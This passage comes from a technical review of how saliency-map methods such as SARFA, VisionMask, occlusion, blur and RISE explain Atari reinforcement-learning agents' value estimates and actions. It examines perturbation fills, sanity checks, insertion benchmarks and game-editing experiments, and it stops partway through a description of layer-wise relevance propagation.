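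This is an advantage for explaining why an agent made a move, but SARFA leaves out the information needed to explain why the critic expects a high score. In the worked example, SARFA gives the queen-like object a score of 0, although hiding it lowers the value by one point. It gives the pawn-like object a score of 0.36, although hiding it leaves the value unchanged.

The same difference appears in Atari games. Huber and colleagues looked at maps from several methods for their Q-networks and found that most regularly highlighted the in-game score, which is a good indicator of the state's value. None of the SARFA maps they looked at did. A value map, unlike a SARFA map, can reveal that a critic has learned an accidental link between certain digits and future reward.

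So a queen can be dark on a SARFA map and bright on a value map without contradiction. Presenting the value map as a list of reasons for the move is a mistake.

### Learning a mask for each action

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) addresses why an agent chooses one action instead of another. Its method, VisionMask, trains a separate neural network to draw saliency maps. The network receives a frame and outputs one mask for each available action, with values from 0 (hide the pixel) to 1 (keep it). Hidden pixels take on a background colour.

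The agent stays fixed during training, while the mask network learns from the agent's responses to masked frames. The training loss has three parts:

- The mask for the action the agent chose should lead the agent to choose it again, and the masks for other actions should steer the agent away from it.
- With the mask inverted, so that only the supposedly unimportant pixels are visible, the agent should have no preference between actions.
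- Each mask should keep only a small part of the frame. Without this rule, a mask that kept everything would satisfy much of the rest.

Unlike SARFA, VisionMask hides many regions at once, so it can account for features that work in combination. It also needs gradients through the agent's network during training, whereas SARFA needs only the network's outputs.

Zuo and colleagues tested it on actor-critic agents in Super Mario Bros, Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, and on Q-networks in the shooter VizDoom and a highway driving simulator. They measured the agents' action outputs, never a value estimate. One measure was how often the agent chose the same action after they had multiplied the frame by the map, so that dark regions of the map turned into background:

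| Environment | VisionMask | SARFA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9% | 16.9% | 80.5% |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 44.8% | 92.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 42.4% | 92.6% |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 76.1% | 83.8% |
| Highway | 98.1% | 97.6% | 82.5% |

These figures exaggerate SARFA's weakness. VisionMask is trained for almost exactly this result, whereas SARFA's scores were never meant to set pixel brightness. If the most important object in a frame scores 0.3, multiplying the frame by the map leaves the object at 30% of its brightness, and the agent may fail to recognise it even though the map ranked it correctly. RISE, by contrast, does well because its maps include almost all pixels, as Zuo and colleagues note, so the agent sees nearly the whole frame.

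A fairer measure uses only the ranking of the pixels. The test starts from a fully hidden frame, uncovers pixels from the highest-scoring down, and tracks the probability of the original action. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. VisionMask scored much higher than SARFA in Super Mario Bros (67.6 against 21.4) and Ms. Pac-Man (62.8 against 15.6), but the two methods were almost level in the environments with Q-networks, VizDoom (18.1 against 17.4) and the highway (25.8 against 25.6).

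A learned mask also carries a risk that SARFA avoids. Training rewards the mask network for any pattern that makes the agent choose the right action, so the network could half-hide pixels in a way that triggers the action without marking what the agent responded to in the original frame. Limiting the mask's size makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

Zuo and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation by editing frames. In one Super Mario Bros frame, the mask for moving left highlighted a piranha plant, and removing the plant made the agent jump to the right instead. The edit shows that the plant mattered in that frame, but the published examples are too few to show how often the masks are correct.

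The choice of fill affects the results too. When Zuo and colleagues varied the fill in Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's score for uncovering pixels was 67.5 with the background colour, 56.9 with a blur and 51.7 with black.

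## Benchmarks of how far the map depends on the perturbation

VisionMask's score for uncovering pixels fell by almost a quarter when the fill was changed from the background colour to black. Other perturbation methods are also sensitive to the fill, because they can only reveal the effects of the changes it makes to the frame.

Suppose a game draws grey and white objects on a black background. The table shows how much three perturbations change the pixel at their centre, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The patches are small enough to fit inside the object, and the blur has the width Greydanus and colleagues used.

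| What is at the centre | Black patch | Grey patch | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty black background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White ball, 2 × 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Grey enemy, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Middle of a large grey wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a perturbation leaves every pixel unchanged, the network receives the same frame and the saliency score is zero, whatever the network has learned. Covering the middle of a grey enemy with a small patch of the same grey therefore can't show whether the network relies on those pixels, and neither can blurring the middle of a plain wall.

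A grey patch on empty background causes the opposite error because it adds a shape with sharp edges. If the critic has learned that grey shapes near the player's ship are dangerous, a patch there lowers the value estimate, and the map is bright where the frame was empty.

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi discussed this problem for image classifiers in 2017, considering a constant colour, noise and blur as ways to delete part of a photo. One response is to look for a neutral fill, which affects the classifier's output as little as possible, but *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* reports that even arguably neutral fills affect both the maps and the tests used to evaluate them. Neutrality is also harder to define for a critic, because a value estimate has no equivalent of a classifier being undecided between its labels.

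### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues measured how much the choice of perturbation matters for reinforcement-learning agents. They trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) for each of Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite, Breakout and Space Invaders. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. Each network received the four most recent frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels.

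One benchmark compared occlusion, blur saliency, RISE, LIME and SARFA on 1,000 states from each game, after trying 4,918 combinations of settings. One test checked whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and another checked whether the pixels the map ranks highest have the most effect on the output. Both tests measured Q-values, since a DQN has no critic.

### Randomising the weights

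Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the first test for image classifiers in 2018. The researcher replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, redraws the map and compares it with the original. The researcher then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what those layers learned.

Huber and colleagues compared the maps by the rank order of their pixels, their local patterns of brightness and the directions of their edges. Pairs of pure noise maps had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures, so a high value indicates a real resemblance. To allow for maps that differ only in sign, the researchers also compared each original with an inverted copy of the new map and kept the higher similarity.

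Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges even when the network's weights were random, but this is probably weak evidence of how much LIME depends on the network. LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels every time, so their boundaries stay in place.

Blur saliency did worse, with maps that changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The maps depended far more on the weights when they replaced the scoring formula with the one for occlusion, which uses only the chosen action's Q-value. They think the original formula caused the problem because it combines the changes in all the actions' outputs, and so measures a general disturbance.

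### Does this apply to a critic?

The repair changed two things at once, because occlusion's formula both uses a single output and keeps the sign of the change. The blur score for a critic also uses a single output, since a critic has only one, but it squares the change and so loses the sign.

A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose that one region in ten contains part of an object and that hiding any other region does nothing. Hiding an object region changes each output by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Randomising the output layer replaces these amounts with new, unrelated ones. With many regions, the maps before and after have the following similarity:

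| Score | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes in nine outputs | 0.80 | Nearly 1 |
| Squared change in one output | 0.31 | Nearly 1 |
| Signed change in one output | 0 | 0 |

Both squared scores rank every object region above every empty one, before and after the output layer changes, so the rank correlation is close to 1 even with a single output. In this model, a squared value map would look nearly as independent of the output layer as the maps Huber and colleagues criticised.

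Real networks are less regular, and nobody appears to have run the check on a critic. Until someone does, keeping the sign of the change is safer and requires no extra computation.

A map that changes little when weights are randomised isn't necessarily wrong, either. When only the output layer is random, the layers below it still respond to the ball and the paddle. Hiding the ball therefore changes the output, even though the output is meaningless, so an accurate map should highlight the ball. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that failing the randomisation check doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. For some combinations of method and task, the network's built-in structure alone can produce maps that look like explanations.

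Passing the check is also weak evidence, because a method that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass easily. Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that don't work, and use the second test to compare the rest.

### Uncovering a frame

The second test is an insertion metric, like the one Zuo and colleagues ran on VisionMask. Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame, either with black or with random grey levels between 0 and 1. They then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), starting with those the map ranks highest, and recorded the network's output for the action the map explains. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs, which equals the curve's average height if the horizontal axis shows the share of pixels uncovered, from 0 to 1. They left out the reverse test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels first, because it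 is too similar to the way perturbation maps are made.

They applied the metric to two quantities. To test how well a map captures the state's value, they used the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its Q-value in the original frame. To test how well it captures the choice of action, they used the advantage, estimated as the chosen action's Q-value minus the unweighted average Q-value over all actions.

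The Q-value is a reasonable substitute for $V(s)$ because the two are equal if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value and the network's predictions are accurate. They can differ in a partly hidden frame, where another action may have the highest Q-value.

The researchers divided by the original Q-value because it varied so much between states. They also tried rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but this gave the most erratic scores of the three options they compared. The network valued some frames more highly when fully hidden than when visible, so a blank frame is not a neutral input for these agents. The researchers suspect that these frames caused the erratic scores, because the rescaling turns their curves upside down.

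### Results for the value of the state

The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. These are average scores for the Q-value, with random maps as a baseline and LIME in its version with the SLIC segmentation algorithm:

| Game and fill in the test | Black occlusion | Grey occlusion | Blur | RISE | LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
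| Pac-Man, random | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, random | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, random | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
| Breakout, black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, random | −0.72 | −0.83 | −1.01 | −0.97 | −0.53 | −2.21 |

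In Pac-Man, black occlusion scored 3.08 when the test also used black, nearly six times the score of random maps. When the test used random fill, black occlusion scored 0.54, below the random maps' 0.85. Grey occlusion scored 2.98 with random fill and 0.32 with black. Changing the test's fill therefore reversed the ranking of the two methods, although the network stayed the same. The same reversal occurred in Frostbite.

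Grey occlusion probably suits the random fill because grey levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 average to mid-grey. The network's first layer combines neighbouring pixels, so it may respond to this noise somewhat as it does to a grey area.

The match between map and test also explains much of black occlusion's success. Suppose each pixel adds a fixed amount to the Q-value when it is visible and nothing when it is black. One-pixel black occlusion measures these amounts, and uncovering the pixels from largest to smallest amount gives the highest possible area under the black test's insertion curve. Real networks aren't additive, so this result isn't guaranteed, but the insertion metric keeps much of the circularity that led Huber and colleagues to reject the deletion test.

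Huber and colleagues conclude that occlusion was best for state value, but with black fill it led only in Pac-Man and Frostbite, the games that the agents played badly. All three versions of LIME did slightly better than occlusion in Space Invaders and much better in Breakout.

RISE came closest to working under both fills. It beat random maps in every row of the table, but in Pac-Man and Frostbite it scored far below occlusion with the colour that suited the test.

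### Why blur saliency scored so low

Blur saliency was close to random in Pac-Man and Frostbite under both fills. This was surprising because one purpose of blurring is to avoid depending on a particular colour. The result seems to count against blur value maps, but the squaring in the score may be partly responsible.

In the earlier example, a frame contains a pellet and an enemy. The value estimate is 2.0 when both are visible, 2.6 with only the pellet and 1.4 with only the enemy. A signed map ranks the pellet first and the enemy last, so the test uncovers the pellet almost at once and the curve stays near 2.6 / 2.0 = 1.3 until the enemy appears at the end. A squared map ranks both objects at the top, so the curve settles at 1.0 almost immediately. The signed map therefore scores about 1.3 and the squared map about 1.0, although both correctly identify the only two objects that affect the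 value estimate.

The metric thus rewards a map for ranking regions that lower the value estimate late. Losing the sign of a region's effect is a defect, but the score doesn't distinguish it from highlighting the wrong regions.

The blur maps in the benchmark also combined the changes in all the Q-values, so they weren't strictly value maps. This may matter less than squaring the changes. If most of each Q-value is the shared value of the state, as Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest, the combined change mainly reflects that shared value. Huber and colleagues tested their signed version of blur saliency with the randomised-weights check but reported no insertion scores for it. Those scores would show how much of the poor result is due to the blur itself.

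### Results for the choice of action

SARFA did best on the advantage, provided that its own perturbation suited the test:

| Game and fill in the test | SARFA, black circles | SARFA, blur | Grey occlusion | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, black | 1.70 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man, random | −0.74 | 1.12 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, random | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
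| Space Invaders, black | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders, random | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Breakout, black | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Breakout, random | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.76 |

With black fill, SARFA with black circles led in every game except Breakout, where one version of LIME led with 0.71. With random fill, those SARFA maps did worse than random maps in all four games, while SARFA with a blur led in Pac-Man and Frostbite and nearly tied with grey occlusion in Space Invaders.

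SARFA's black-circle maps scored 0.83 for state value in Pac-Man under black fill, compared with 3.08 for black occlusion. This is consistent with the inspected SARFA maps, which did not highlight the score display. Success at explaining actions is therefore not a good reason to choose a method for explaining value estimates.

Huber and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question. In Pac-Man, black occlusion tests how an object's presence affects the agent's estimate of the state. In a game like Enduro, with a green landscape, a black patch would add a strange object instead of removing one.

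### Breakout and the spread of the scores

Breakout doesn't fit the pattern of the other games. Its best state-value score under black fill was 7.48, for LIME with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm. Every original frame has a normalised Q-value of 1, so the network's value estimates for the partly uncovered frames were on average more than seven times those for the originals. Random maps also scored above 1, at 2.13.

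One possible explanation is that Breakout shows its black background wherever the player has destroyed a brick, so a half-uncovered wall looks like a wall full of holes. The network may predict a high reward from such a wall because a ball that gets behind the bricks scores quickly. If so, the test partly measures how well uncovering the screen in a map's order produces promising tunnels through the wall.

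The scores also varied widely between states. LIME's average of 7.48 had a standard deviation of 9.6, and black occlusion's average of 3.08 in Pac-Man had a standard deviation of 3.2. This variation arises partly from dividing by the original Q-value. If a partly hidden frame raises the Q-value by 10, the normalised curve rises by 10 in a state originally worth 1, but by only 0.2 in a state originally worth 50. States with low Q-values can therefore dominate the average.

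If the 1,000 states were independent, a standard deviation of 3.2 would give the average a standard error of about 0.1, and the gap between 3.08 and 0.53 in Pac-Man would be far too large to be chance. But the states come from continuous play, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the uncertainty is greater. The results also don't show how much they would change with a second agent trained on the same game.

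Smaller differences in score mean little. When the researchers measured the advantage under random fill, random maps beat all seven of the originally tested versions in Space Invaders and Frostbite. In Space Invaders, though, they led by only 0.89 to 0.87 with a standard deviation of about 4, which is effectively a tie. Even so, the methods did no better than chance, which is a poor result.

### How the settings were chosen

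Huber and colleagues tuned each method on the same metric they used to compare the methods. They averaged the scores under black and random fill, standardised the results for the Q-value and the advantage, added the two and looked for the settings with the highest total. This is better than adjusting a map until it looks right, but it means the final scores partly measure how well each method can be tuned to the metric.

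The researchers also tuned some methods more than others. Blur saliency has one setting, the radius, so they tried ten versions of the method. They tried 20 versions of SARFA and 40 of occlusion. The other 4,848 versions were of RISE and LIME, and the best of thousands of noisy scores tends to look better than the best of ten.

The tuning used ten states from the 1,000-state Pac-Man stream that was also used in the final test. The overlap is only 1%, but the researchers chose this set from 22 candidates because testing on it ranked 28 versions of occlusion in nearly the same order as testing on the full stream (rank correlation about 0.95). The set may represent the stream less well for LIME than for occlusion, and Pac-Man states may be a poor guide to Breakout.

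The researchers excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map. This ruled out the best radius for blur saliency, 2 pixels, which took 5.8 seconds and had a tuning score of 3.08. The best radius within the limit was 3 pixels, with a score of 0.94. The limit also ruled out the best occlusion setting, a one-pixel black patch.

The reversed definition of SARFA's $K$ mentioned earlier comes from the appendix of the preprint by Huber and colleagues. The journal version gives the same formula as Puri and colleagues, except that it swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. Both versions report the same scores, so the simplest explanation is that only the appendix was wrong.

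### Can the metric be trusted?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that tests of this kind can be unreliable. They compared four saliency methods on 10,000 images, using one classifier of small colour photos. They added an edge detector as a baseline, which marks outlines in the photo without using the network.

Their main test deleted up to 100 pixels, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the drop in the classifier's confidence. They deleted each pixel by replacing it with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour. A different method came out best with each type of replacement. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, which should preserve confidence, the ranking roughly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best.

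Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this to the fill. Giving every pixel along an edge the same average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its outline visible, so the classifier can still use the shape. Random colours destroy the outline more thoroughly. An outline could also survive in an Atari frame if a researcher replaces an enemy's pixels one by one with grey, because a grey silhouette remains on the black background.

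They also measured how consistently a test ranks the methods from one image to the next. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked near the bottom. Without it, the same test reached 0.37, and with random colours only 0.13. The method with the best average score may therefore give the worst map of a particular image.

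Tomsett and colleagues stress that these figures come from a single network and show only that such metrics can be unreliable. They recommend using several metrics and looking for the causes of any disagreement. Huber and colleagues followed this advice by using two fills and two outputs, but they didn't report how consistent the rankings were from frame to frame. This is a serious gap because their results had large standard deviations and most interpretations of value maps look at only a handful of frames.

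### Newer tests

Later work has added more metrics but no comparable benchmark for critics. Zuo and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on six environments, but these measured the agents' action outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is the drop in output after removing the top features. Another is whether the scores add up to the change in output between the original input and a baseline.

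The second test would catch a failure that the first can miss. In the earlier example of two enemies that could each block a corridor alone, the scores from removing one enemy at a time add up to zero, although removing both changes the value estimate by 1.0. But as the review points out, methods designed to make the scores add up to the total change pass such a test trivially.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses another source of unfairness, in tests of language models. When used as masks, some maps remove much more information from the input than others, and this alone can lower a method's score on the usual metrics. The paper's metrics correct for the expected loss of information. A similar correction would help with the masking test by Zuo and colleagues, in which RISE did well because its maps left most of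 the frame visible.

All these metrics are indirect because nobody knows what the network relies on. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that an explanation can be verified only against a system whose workings are known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as two differentiable programs, both of which exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a standard emulator in all 64 games tested. A researcher can ask which byte of a game's code affects a given pixel and check the answer against the code.

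This gives researchers a complex system with known answers for testing saliency methods, but the system is the console, not an agent that plays on it. Maier and colleagues don't rank any saliency methods, and their work can't show which value map of a trained critic is correct. To test the fills directly, a researcher could write a simple critic by hand, such as one that counts only the remaining bricks, and see which perturbations produce a map of the bricks.

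## Tests that change the game and watch the agent

If a bright region of a saliency map shows what an agent relies on, changing that part of the game should change the agent's behaviour in predictable ways. Atrey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that researchers had rarely checked the explanations they drew from saliency maps. They then tested such explanations by changing the game, and most of the predictions failed. A later study found that saliency did predict behaviour. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies used the maps to predict different things.

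### Frames the game could never draw

An Atari game draws each frame from its state, such as the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick. Blurring changes the picture but not the state. Atrey and colleagues object that no state of the game would produce the blurred picture, so the network's output for it may not mean anything. A critic is trained only on frames the agent encounters, so its value estimate for a half-blurred ball is an extrapolation, and a jump in that estimate could come from the unfamiliar blur.

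They sort interventions by what changes, relative to the concepts a researcher cares about:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the screen across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the player to a new position |

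"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a clumsy intervention that changes more than the experimenter intended. Blurs and grey patches are distortions. Object saliency is harder to classify, because a frame with an enemy painted out may be one the game could produce. In the original Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the console sometimes leaves an enemy out of a frame because it can't draw every moving object at once.

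Atrey and colleagues prefer to edit the state and have the game render the result. This is difficult in the standard Atari environment, which exposes its state only as a screen image or as 1,024 bits of memory (*ToyBox*, 2018). Toybox provides rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause these games at any frame, export the state, change it and resume play (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *Toybox*, 2019). The games aren't exact copies, but agents trained on the Toybox versions of Breakout and Amidar scored about as well as agents trained on the originals.

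Even a valid game frame may be unlike anything the agent has seen. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a Q-network in Amidar, where the player earns points by travelling along the segments of a grid. Before play began, they either marked one to four segments as already travelled or moved the player's starting position. The agent then mostly stood still. In one example, marking a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude. The altered games weren't much harder in themselves, since an agent trained with random starting positions collected 90% as much reward as the ordinary agent did in the ordinary game.

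Witty and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates with the rewards the agent later collected. In ordinary play the errors were small and centred on zero, but in the altered states the estimates were consistently too high. Where the agent did worst, the network's last-layer activations were also far from those for its training states. Editing the state therefore guarantees a legal frame, but that frame may still be unlike those the network was trained on. A value map of an edited frame may faithfully explain an estimate that is badly wrong.

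### A claim that an experiment can refute

To make readings of maps testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the tunnel in Breakout, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle so that the ball goes towards it. The researcher then edits the game while preserving the concept, for example by moving the tunnel to the left, and measures the average saliency in a box around the object. If the agent has learned to identify tunnels, the bright region should move with the tunnel.

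A prediction may fail because the map misrepresents what affects the network's output, or because the map is accurate but the network has learned something other than the researcher's concept. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Atrey and colleagues tested agents they had trained on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps with A2C, a close relative of A3C. These agents had no memory, unlike those of Greydanus and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits wouldn't work well on an agent with memory, because it could still hold information from before the edit.

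### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Their Breakout example starts from a frame in which the blur saliency map is bright around a tunnel. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, both alone and together with the ball and paddle. The bright pattern didn't reappear at the new tunnel in either case. When they slid the whole wall sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the map as the wall moved left and brighter as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. They conclude that the brightness depends heavily on location, so it isn't evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

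This evidence consists of pictures of a few edited frames, without measurements. It also covers only part of the claim, because Atrey and colleagues checked where the saliency map was bright but not where the agent then sent the ball.

The result doesn't show that the map was wrong either. Suppose a critic has learned to add 2 points to its estimate for a tunnel on the left but only 0.2 for the same tunnel on the right. Hiding the tunnel gives a squared score of 2 on the left and 0.02 on the right, so an accurate map would be a hundred times brighter on the left. Networks of this kind can easily learn such a difference between sides because, although their convolutional layers respond to a pattern in the same way almost anywhere on the screen, the next layer has separate weights for each position.

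Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour of a Breakout agent trained with PPO and found that it finished tunnels faster in some places than in others. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving an almost finished tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to clear the remaining brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have done about equally well on the left and right, but this one cleared bricks in one column near the centre very quickly, and those in the column to its left and some in the upper left a little more slowly. The other bricks took longer, all about the same time. When they watched the agent play, it hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

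This was a different agent from the one that Atrey and colleagues mapped, so the explanation is likely but not proven. If the A2C agent was similarly lopsided, its map changed correctly and people misinterpreted it. Tosch and colleagues partly take this view, since they trace misleading maps to researchers' assumptions about the agent and the game. Neither experiment tested the agent that first led to the "tunneling mode" interpretation.

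Greydanus and colleagues noticed that both the actor's and the critic's saliency maps in Space Invaders tended to highlight the area above the ship, and suggested that this might help determine whether the ship was protected from enemy fire. Tosch and colleagues tested this in Toybox by removing two of the three shields and, in a separate test, all three. Their agent's preferred positions didn't appear to change. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because they again used a different agent and random play does fairly well in Toybox's Space Invaders.

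### Altering the score in Amidar

The Amidar agent's saliency maps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the score is a good indicator of how far a familiar game has progressed. Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent used the score to follow similar paths in each game.

They altered the display in four ways, ran 50 samples of each and recorded the first 1,000 steps. They measured saliency as the average over a box of 25 by 15 pixels around the score. They then calculated how the reward and the saliency differed from those in the original game, and correlated the two differences:

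| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes affected the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. The saliency pattern of the score changed little. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, because the maps stayed similar when the agent's performance differed.

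The paper's text describes the object correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in its table they are significant for all but one, the fixed score ($p = 0.20$). For blur saliency, the correlations are significant for the resets ($p = 0.0015$) and the falling score ($p = 0.007$) but not for the other two.

The disagreement makes little difference to the conclusion. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. The published $p$-values match a sample of 1,000, which suggests that the researchers treated each time step as an independent observation, although neighbouring steps in a game are closely related. When an agent died early, they kept its reward at the last value but set its saliency to zero, which can produce a correlation by itself.

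Even a faithful saliency map might not have changed. Blurring the score measures how much the output changes when the digits become illegible, whatever the number is. An agent that relies on the score could be affected about equally by losing a correct score and losing a wrong one, even though seeing the wrong score could make it play differently. The score can therefore stay bright on the map while the agent's play changes a lot.

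The experiment even supports the simplest reading of the map. The bright score suggested that the network's output depended on the display, and altering the display changed how the agent played. But the experiment did not test a dark region for comparison. If altering a dark region had worsened the agent's play just as much, the map would not have helped to find what mattered.

The hypothesis that the agent follows a memorised path had less support. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and the random numbers as harmful to performance. If the agent used the exact score to look up each move, a display stuck at one number should have been just as disruptive. The agent may instead have been sensitive to sudden jumps in the digits.

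### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured again. These are the correlations between distance and saliency, where a negative number means that closer enemies were brighter:

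| Enemy | Object, observed | Object, moved | Blur, observed | Blur, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues write that they found no correlation between enemy distance and saliency for any of the methods, but their table shows one for blur saliency. All five observed correlations are negative, and every $p$-value is below $10^{-8}$. The pattern is consistent across enemies, even allowing for the similarity of neighbouring frames. The impression that closer enemies were brighter was right for blur maps, although distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in saliency.

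Two of the observed correlations for objects are significant, but they have opposite signs. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because the published $p$-value of 0.35 fits −0.030 in a sample of 1,000 frames.

Moving the enemies had little effect on their saliency. For blur maps, only enemy 1 shows a significant correlation ($p = 0.01$), with the expected sign. Enemy 1 was salient more often than the others, so it provided more data. The $p$-values suggest roughly 400 measurements for enemy 1 and 110 for enemy 2. With 110 measurements, a true correlation of −0.2 would be significant only a little more than half the time. Choosing enemies that were already salient also narrows the range of saliency, which tends to weaken any correlation. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong effect of distance, but a weak effect remains possible.

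If distance has little effect, the pattern in the observed frames must have another cause. The enemies follow fixed loops, so their distance from the player correlates with their location on the board and with how far the game has progressed. An agent could learn when and where danger occurs without comparing the player's position with an enemy's.

Tosch and colleagues found signs of this in an A2C agent. They replaced the enemies' fixed loops with other movement rules, including random turns and direct pursuit of the player. When enemies started close by, the agent at first did surprisingly well because it used the jump button to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the one it had trained on. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. A faithful saliency map of such a network would show little response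 to distance from enemies.

If every game goes nearly the same way, a critic could likewise predict much of the reward from the score display and make little use of an enemy's distance.

### Actor or critic?

It isn't clear whether Atrey and colleagues measured saliency for the actor's output or the value estimate in the Amidar tests. Their Breakout maps show both, but the correlation tables for Amidar don't specify which was used. The paper describes saliency as a difference in logits, which would normally mean the actor's output, but a diagram in the appendix treats the value estimate as one of the logits.

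In the instructions for their published code, *Saliency-Maps*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen explain how to make the maps and apply the edits, but they don't say which output the blur scores use. The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues released with the original method runs the scoring function separately for the actor and the critic. The Amidar numbers are therefore evidence about blur saliency in an actor-critic agent, but not specifically about value maps.

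If the numbers did come from the critic, comparing them with reward would be a poor test, because an edit could change the value estimate a lot without affecting play, or ruin the agent's play while the estimate stayed high.

### Attention profiles that tracked behaviour

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in November 2025 and has since been through revisions, reports a closer link between saliency and behaviour. Its basic measure is an attention profile. The researchers label the objects in 50 frames, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over the frames. The profile shows how the agent's saliency is divided among the labelled objects. ("Attention" here is only a name for saliency, since these networks have no built-in attention.)

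The main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

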